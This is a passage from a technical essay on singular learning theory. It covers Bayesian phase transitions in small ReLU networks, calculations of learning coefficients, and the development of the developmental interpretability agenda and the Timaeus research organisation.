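At θ = 0 the two weight vectors point in opposite directions. As θ grows they rotate towards each other, and at θ = π/2 they coincide. The function is then 2·ReLU(x₂ − ⅓), which a single node can compute. Carroll compares a two-node phase, in which both effective weights have length close to 1, with a one-node phase, in which one effective weight has length close to 0 and the other close to 2.

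At θ = π/2, both phases contain true parameters, but the one-node phase holds most of the posterior and the two-node phase holds extremely little. The one-node phase overtakes the two-node phase at about θ = 1.26, even though a single node always has a small error between there and π/2 ≈ 1.57. Carroll interprets this as a first-order transition in which lower complexity outweighs a small loss of accuracy.

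A direct calculation supports the accuracy half of this explanation. The one-node function 2·ReLU(sin θ·x₂ − ⅓) differs from the truth only near the two boundaries, and for θ above about 1.02 its divergence is

K = cos³θ / (24·sin θ).

This error is 0.0044 at θ = 1.1, 0.0013 at θ = 1.26 and zero at π/2. As n grows, the error matters more relative to the saving in complexity, so the critical angle would move towards π/2.

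The complexity half is harder to establish, since Watanabe's formula requires an analytic K and the K of a ReLU network is not analytic. Carroll concludes that the RLCT is not well defined here and relies instead on a bound by Watanabe,

F_n ≤ n·S_n + λ_ReLU·log n,

where S_n is the empirical loss of the true distribution and 2·λ_ReLU is the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. That number is nine for θ strictly between 0 and π/2, and five at π/2. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, likewise bound the free energy of deep ReLU networks that have more layers than necessary.

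Carroll writes that the bound predicts the experimental result, but this is too strong, because an upper bound on the free energy of the whole posterior does not determine which of two phases has more posterior mass. Nine is also the wrong count for two nodes that share a boundary, because their combined contribution to the network's output can be split between them in any proportion.

The volume definition of λ works without an analytic K, and one can apply it directly:

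| Configuration | Carroll's count | Half the count | λ from volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nodes with different boundaries, 0 < θ < π/2 | 9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Two nodes sharing a boundary, θ = π/2 | 9 | 4.5 | 8/3 |
| One node working, the other off, θ = π/2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |

If the nodes have different boundaries, scaling frees two of the nine parameters and K is quadratic in the other seven, so λ = 7/2. If one node is off throughout the square, its four parameters are free. Scaling the working node frees one more, which leaves four parameters that affect K, so λ = 2.

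If the nodes share a boundary, the two scalings and the split of the output between the nodes can vary without changing the function. K is quadratic in four other combinations of the parameters. The remaining two combinations move the boundaries apart. A separation of δ causes an error of size δ on a strip of width δ, so K grows as δ³. Each of these two combinations therefore contributes 1/3 instead of 1/2, and λ = 2 + 2/3.

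At θ = π/2, the odds in favour of the one-node phase should therefore grow as n^(2/3), which is a factor of 100 at n = 1,000, ignoring constants. The difference in λ explains the near-absence of the two-node phase, which Carroll had called more surprising than the success of the one-node phase. In related work, Murfet and colleagues found that λ was lower when the true distribution was simpler, in small networks with ReLU and with SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

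The definition of the phases also affects the measured share of samples in each. Two nodes with effective weights of lengths 0.5 and 1.5 can compute the true function at θ = π/2, but this configuration belongs to neither phase. Carroll acknowledges that the fixed regions sort the samples imperfectly, and that more samples fall outside both regions at intermediate angles.

Carroll's other reservation is that the prior may favour the one-node phase, because it is centred at zero, where the weights of an unused node can lie. The same behaviour appeared with a flatter prior, but the Markov chains then became unstable and produced samples with very high loss, so this check is weak.

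The prior density does not explain the result, though. For a node with fixed q_i·w_i and q_i·b_i, the normal density is greatest when the absolute value of q_i equals the length of the vector formed by w_i and b_i. At θ = π/2, this maximum is the same whether one node produces the whole function or two nodes share it. Any advantage must come from the amount of prior probability around the one-node solutions, which λ partly measures.

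### Three nodes that can cancel

The second experiment tests orientation reversal with a three-node model and the true function Σ ReLU(⟨w_i, x⟩ − ⅓). The true weight vectors have length 1 and point at 60°, 180° and 300°. Carroll then stretches the one at 180° by a factor ϑ that ranges from 1 to 3.

At ϑ = 1 the three vectors add up to zero, so two configurations match the true function exactly. In one, every node points outwards and none is active in the triangle around the origin. In the other, the nodes point inwards, all three are active in the triangle, and their slopes cancel there. Post 4 calls these the non-weight-annihilation and weight-annihilation phases. Carroll later agreed with a reader that the names were poor, since the weights add up to zero in both.

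The outward configuration held more of the posterior at every value of ϑ, including ϑ = 1, so there was no first-order transition. The inward configuration disappeared from the samples at about ϑ = 2. Carroll classifies this as a second-order transition that destroys a phase.

Carroll suspected that the two configurations have the same λ at ϑ = 1 and differ only in finer geometry. The volume count confirms this. Scaling leaves three of the 13 parameters free, and in both configurations the other ten change the output in linearly independent ways, so λ = 5 for each. In the thesis, a calculation for a simpler network indicates that the preference depends strongly on the errors that arise where the nodes must cancel. A wider range of inputs makes these errors relatively smaller.

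Two further differences favour the outward configuration. An inward node is active on about two thirds of the square, compared with one third for an outward node, so an error in its weights affects more inputs. The inward configuration also needs c = −1 instead of c = 0, and the prior density there is lower by a factor of about 1.65. The posterior in this experiment thus assigns different probabilities to equally accurate solutions for reasons other than λ.

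The label "second-order" is doubtful. Carroll told a reader that reversed configurations are always local minima of K, though not always global ones. If so, no phase is destroyed at ϑ = 2, and the inward configuration has only become too improbable to appear among 80,000 samples. Its error grows steadily as ϑ increases. K is (ϑ − 1)²/6 when the inward weights keep their reversed values and c is the best constant, although adjusting the weights can reduce this. The value of ϑ at which the inward configuration stops appearing would then depend on n and on the number of samples.

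### From ReLU to other networks, and from data to training

In reply to a reader, Carroll said that the general phenomenon does not depend on ReLU, although the exact list of symmetries does. The smooth "swish" function can be so close to ReLU that the two are numerically indistinguishable on a computer. Networks using the two functions then have practically identical loss landscapes and posteriors, even though their exact symmetries differ.

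A larger difference from ordinary training is that Carroll varies the true distribution in both experiments and samples a new posterior each time. Engineers usually train a network on one data distribution and observe sudden changes as SGD proceeds. Murfet distinguishes Bayesian phase transitions, in which the posterior shifts between regions, from dynamical ones, which occur during training. Post 4 covers only the Bayesian kind, and Carroll calls the connection to SGD one of the fundamental open questions.

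The reader who had questioned the terminology suggested that the gap may be narrower for modern transformers, which often see each training example only once, so that training time roughly tracks the number of data points. Carroll broadly agreed, and also agreed that transitions over training time or sample size probably matter more than changes in the truth. Carroll added that changes in the truth could still be informative about what happens when developers include or exclude certain data.

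The reader also asked about grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The improvement can take most of the training time, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden transition. Carroll's best guess was that the network passes through many transitions in that period, each to a region of equal accuracy and lower λ.

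## From the sequence to developmental interpretability and Timaeus

Post 4 left open how Bayesian phase transitions relate to ordinary training. This became one of the central problems of developmental interpretability, a research agenda published less than three weeks later. Most of the people and ideas behind the agenda were in place before the sequence came out.

On 18 January 2023, Jesse Hoogland, then in a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, published *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a shorter introduction to SLT. Hoogland was "deeply indebted" to Carroll's 2021 thesis, and Carroll's sequence recommends Hoogland's post as preliminary reading. Hoogland already linked phase transitions during learning to the geometry of the loss, and called the relation between Bayesian inference and SGD the "overall biggest source of doubt".

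Murfet came to the idea of applying SLT to alignment by another route. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet said that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student with a background in mathematics, had asked whether SLT could be useful for alignment. Murfet at first said no, but after reading more about alignment sketched how the phases of Bayesian learning might help explain how structure develops in a network, by analogy with developmental biology. These ideas were still preliminary in mid-2023, and Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students then developed them.

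The workshop for which Carroll prepared the sequence brought these people together. Its organisers announced a week of online lectures from 19 June and a second week in person in Berkeley in *Singularities against the Singularity*, where they already presented SLT as a path to tools for "studying and detecting phase transitions during training". Lin (2023) added in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* that the lectures would end with an outline of a research agenda. Carroll published his last two posts during the workshop, one on the second day of the lectures and the other on the first day in Berkeley.

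On 12 July, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) set out the main ideas of the agenda that replaced Carroll's planned alignment post. On 22 October, its four authors became the core team of Timaeus, a new research organisation, with Murfet as research director and Hoogland as executive director. According to *Announcing Timaeus*, they had been planning the organisation since June and had a $142,000 grant.

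### How much the sequence contributed

The sequence did not launch the work on its own. The workshop was already planned when Carroll wrote the posts, and the agenda's founders knew the theory from Watanabe's books, Murfet's seminars and Carroll's thesis. The thesis may have influenced them more than the sequence did, since Hoogland had drawn on it months earlier. Hoogland's introduction also seems to have reached more readers than the sequence. *Singular Learning Theory*, LessWrong's page on the topic, lists it with 215 points, against 97 for Carroll's opening post and between 31 and 62 for the next three.

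The sequence's documented role is as teaching material. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* refers readers to it for background and to post 4 for the SLT view of phase transitions, and thanks Carroll for reviewing a draft. Carroll went on to write more teaching material, including a post with Edmund Lau that explains later work on phase transitions in a toy neural network. That post is on Timaeus's reading list, *Learn about SLT*.

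The Timaeus announcement lists Carroll as an independent collaborator. With money from Lightspeed Grants, he co-wrote papers on how transformers develop during training. He then joined the Gradient Institute, where he works on tools for AI safety assurance in a post that Timaeus jointly funds.

### What the agenda proposed

Mechanistic interpretability usually studies a finished network to find circuits, groups of connected components that together carry out a computation. Developmental interpretability would instead follow how such structures form during training, one phase transition at a time. A main example is the induction head, a part of a transformer that continues a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier. Induction heads form fairly abruptly, at a visible bump in the loss curve.

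The agenda took from SLT the idea of a phase as a region with its own balance of accuracy and complexity, and used the free energy formula to explain why the posterior moves between regions. It also took two quantities, λ and the singular fluctuation, as possible ways to detect these transitions. If λ changes abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, a transition may have occurred that the loss curve does not show. In the best case, developers could then see when a dangerous capability was forming and stop the training run.

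The authors listed four ways in which the plan could fail. Phase transitions might produce only a few of the important structures, or they might happen too often for anyone to sort. Each might involve most of the network, so researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network every time. Or the resulting structures might not fit together into an account of the finished model. The authors set aside six months for checks on known examples. In *Announcing Timaeus*, the founders said the strongest critique they knew was doubt about how common the transitions are and whether they make a good target for alignment.

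Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the agenda for LessWrong, considered it one of the most interesting in the field but was not convinced that phase transitions should be central to it. She would have emphasised generalisation more. She also noted that SLT lacked a link from ideal Bayesian inference to SGD or another practical algorithm, and an explanation of what sets neural networks apart from other singular models. The second point is close to Skalse's complaint.

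### A Bayesian transition behind a dynamical one

The missing link to SGD is the one post 4 left open. The agenda acknowledges that in physics an individual particle, the nearest analogue of a single training run, has no phase transitions. It still conjectures that most of the sudden changes seen in training are phase transitions in the sense of SLT, because the same loss geometry shapes both the posterior and the training path.

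Murfet later gave a more exact version. In a dynamical phase transition, a critical point α (a point where the gradient of the loss is zero) dominates the path for a while, and then another critical point β with lower loss takes over. The free energy formula compares the neighbourhoods of the two points:

F_β − F_α ≈ −n·(L_α − L_β) + (λ_β − λ_α)·log n.

If β has the higher learning coefficient, the first term favours β and the second favours α. The first grows faster, so the posterior's preference switches from α to β as n increases, at the point where n/log n equals (λ_β − λ_α)/(L_α − L_β). If β has the lower coefficient, both terms favour β from the start and there is no switch. Murfet therefore argues that, when n is large enough, the only real obstruction to a Bayesian transition "standing behind" the dynamical one is a second critical point whose λ is not higher than the first's.

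This condition gives no information about whether or when SGD will move from α to β. The formula also requires each critical point to have the lowest loss in its region, but gradient descent can leave a critical point only if the loss decreases in some nearby direction or noise moves it away.

Deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together, give the conjecture some support. When trained from small weights, they tend to find a good low-rank approximation first and then raise the rank step by step, so loss falls and λ rises. Murfet told Filan that this is exactly the SLT picture, but that extending it to neural networks in general is a big leap.

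### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Testing the condition in other networks requires an estimate of λ near a particular parameter w*, the local learning coefficient (LLC). *Quantifying degeneracy in singular models via the learning coefficient* adapts the idea behind WBIC. Averaged over the flattened posterior, n·L_n(w) exceeds its value at the best parameter by about λ·log n. Restricting the average to the surroundings of w* and rearranging gives

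λ̂(w*) = (average of n·L_n(w) − n·L_n(w*)) / log n.

Multiplying the posterior by exp(−(γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²) concentrates it near w*, and a larger γ concentrates it more tightly. For losses of w² and w⁴, the estimate gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

Researchers estimate the average from samples generated by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The sampler starts at w*, and each step follows the loss gradient on a small batch of data, pulls the parameters back towards w* and adds random noise. If w* is not a local minimum, as is common in the middle of training, the sampler can find nearby points with lower loss, and the estimate can even be negative.

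Murfet had been "extremely pessimistic" that such estimates would ever work for models with a hundred million parameters, because nobody can sample the posterior of a large network accurately. Deep linear networks allowed a direct check, since the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had derived their exact coefficients. SGLD gave relatively accurate estimates for these networks at up to a hundred million parameters. This may be because the LLC depends on features of the posterior that even crude samples capture. For language models, there are no exact values to compare with. Murfet trusts changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute size.

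### Polygons in a toy model

The first full test was *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), by Chen, Lau and colleagues. The network has to reproduce six inputs, only one of which is non-zero at a time, after compressing them into two hidden units. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2×6 matrix and b is a vector of six biases, for 18 parameters in all. The columns of W, drawn as arrows in the plane, form regular polygons at the most important critical points.

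Chen and colleagues listed 18 low-loss critical points. Every SGD run they report settled on a plateau at one of them, and some runs passed through several, such as two kinds of square and then a pentagon. In all the moves they observed between critical points, the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose, as Murfet's condition requires.

They also checked that the posterior makes such a switch at a moderate number of data points. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. (Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so only 17 of the hexagon's 18 parameters count, and half of 17 is 8.5.) The two leading terms of the free energy give a switch at about n = 445, and including the constant terms moves it to 601. In samples from the posterior at values of n between 100 and 1,200, the hexagon overtook the pentagon at about 600.

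This is much better evidence for the free energy formula than Carroll's two-well examples, because it uses a neural network and predicts the crossing in advance. It also shows how much the constants matter at this scale.

The evidence about SGD is weaker. Chen and colleagues drew their hypothesis that dynamical transitions have Bayesian counterparts from the toy model, and tests on the same model did not refute it. The comparison of free energies also covers only two regions at a time, so it can predict a switch that the posterior as a whole never makes. For example, a pentagon with one positive bias has a loss of 0.06180 and λ = 8.5, so it would overtake the plain pentagon near n = 1,600, but the hexagon displaces both well before then.

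### Stages in transformers

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), by Hoogland, Wang, Carroll and colleagues, moved to larger models. In-context learning is a model's ability to improve its predictions using earlier parts of the same input. The paper follows it in language models of about 3 million parameters that contain only attention layers, and in transformers of about 50,000 parameters that infer a linear relationship from examples in their input.

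The authors estimated the LLC throughout training. They also recorded the models' outputs at successive points and used principal component analysis to reduce them to a path in a few dimensions. They used both methods to divide training into stages, many of which are hard to see in the loss. Murfet told Filan that the language model passed through four or five stages, and that preliminary results for GPT-2 Small, with 160 million parameters, looked similar. He said that reading the stages off the loss curve alone would have felt like "tea leaf reading".

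Finding a stage does not establish that a phase transition occurred. In the toy model, researchers know the critical points and can assign each posterior sample to a polygon. Nobody knows the critical points of a language model, so a change in the LLC shows that the local geometry has changed, but not that the posterior would jump between two regions. Murfet also expects few transitions in large models to involve the whole network. While one structure is forming, another part of the model may be memorising the names of US presidents, and the loss keeps falling. Murfet's group therefore began to estimate LLCs for single components, such as one attention head, with all other weights held fixed.

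Carroll returned to the trade-off between accuracy and complexity in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (January 2025), written with Hoogland, Farrugia-Roberts and Murfet. They trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a limited set of tasks. With an intermediate variety of tasks, the models first behaved like ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks, and later specialised in the tasks they had seen. They suggest that the general solution is simpler but less accurate on the training tasks, so the trade-off shifts against it as training goes on. LLC estimates supported this ordering. Carroll's second two-well example was meant to illustrate a similar argument, with the number of data points in place of training time.

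### A test of how long transitions take

If free energy governs dynamical transitions, it might also help predict their timing. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether the time a network takes to grok grows exponentially with the resulting drop in free energy. Lakkapragada based this hypothesis on the Arrhenius law, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to temperature and to the energy barrier the molecules must cross.

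Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs, and only 168 of them grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the grokking delay fell as the change in free energy rose. Lakkapragada considers this negative slope consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit was weak. The printed formula also subtracts the later free energy from the earlier one, so the slope should be positive if the hypothesis holds. The negative slope agrees with the hypothesis only if the subtraction runs the other way.

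A second test on 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive, since the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions. The hypothesis itself also has a problem. In the Arrhenius law, the speed of a transition depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which the difference between the states does not determine. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barrier to future work. These results are therefore only weak evidence for or against SLT.

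The same paper reports how LLC estimates vary with the difficulty of the task. For a product of two matrices with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and rank r, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve was 87.3r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is somewhat low. For polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, the estimates fell below half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada attributes this to singularities that arise when the inputs are confined to an interval, but the model remains regular because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. The estimates are more likely low because high powers of a number below 1 are tiny, so the loss barely depends on their coefficients, and because 500 data points cannot determine 1,000 coefficients. With finite data, nearly flat directions then affect the estimate as if they were flat.

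### From transitions to training data

Timaeus's own work moved towards the effect of data on structure. In April 2025 Baker and colleagues published *Structural Inference*, which *Developmental Interpretability*, the agenda's website, lists among its papers. They shift the training distribution slightly, for example towards computer code, and ask how the posterior average of some quantity φ tied to one component would respond. If the shift changes the loss by a small multiple h of ΔL, the rate of response is

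d⟨φ⟩/dh = −n·Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ⟨φ⟩ is the posterior average and Cov is the covariance under the posterior. This response is the susceptibility. Samples near the trained parameter are enough to estimate it, with no retraining. In a language model of 3 million parameters, the pattern of susceptibilities separated induction heads from heads that track common sequences of words. The method requires no phase transition.

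*Patterning* (2026) reverses the procedure and looks for changes to the data that would produce a desired change in structure. By reweighting training examples, the researchers sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit in a small language model. In a balanced-parentheses task, they steered training towards one of two algorithms by targeting their LLCs. A footnote acknowledges that the reasoning assumes SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours. The experiments show that the interventions can work in small models, but they don't establish that this assumption holds in general.

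The organisation's stated aims changed in a similar way. In February 2024, *Timaeus's First Four Months* listed as a main uncertainty whether anyone could estimate SLT's central quantities at sufficient scale. A year later, in *Timaeus in 2024*, the team reported applying its techniques to models with billions of parameters. Hoogland's *SLT for AI Safety* (2025) introduced a version of the programme based on a position paper that Carroll co-wrote. This version's main questions are how training data determine the algorithms a model learns, and how those algorithms generalise.

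Outside descriptions still give phase transitions a larger role. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the approach as an attempt to understand training as a sequence of phase transitions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists them among the field's questions.

In 2026 Timaeus's leaders and the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute founded a larger nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains that the new name alludes partly to the resolution of singularities, the technique behind Watanabe's theorems. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports its main funding. SLT is one of the nonprofit's several research bets, alongside methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders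 hope that SLT can show when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour, and they look to the other methods to decide what that behaviour should be. They do not mention phase transitions.
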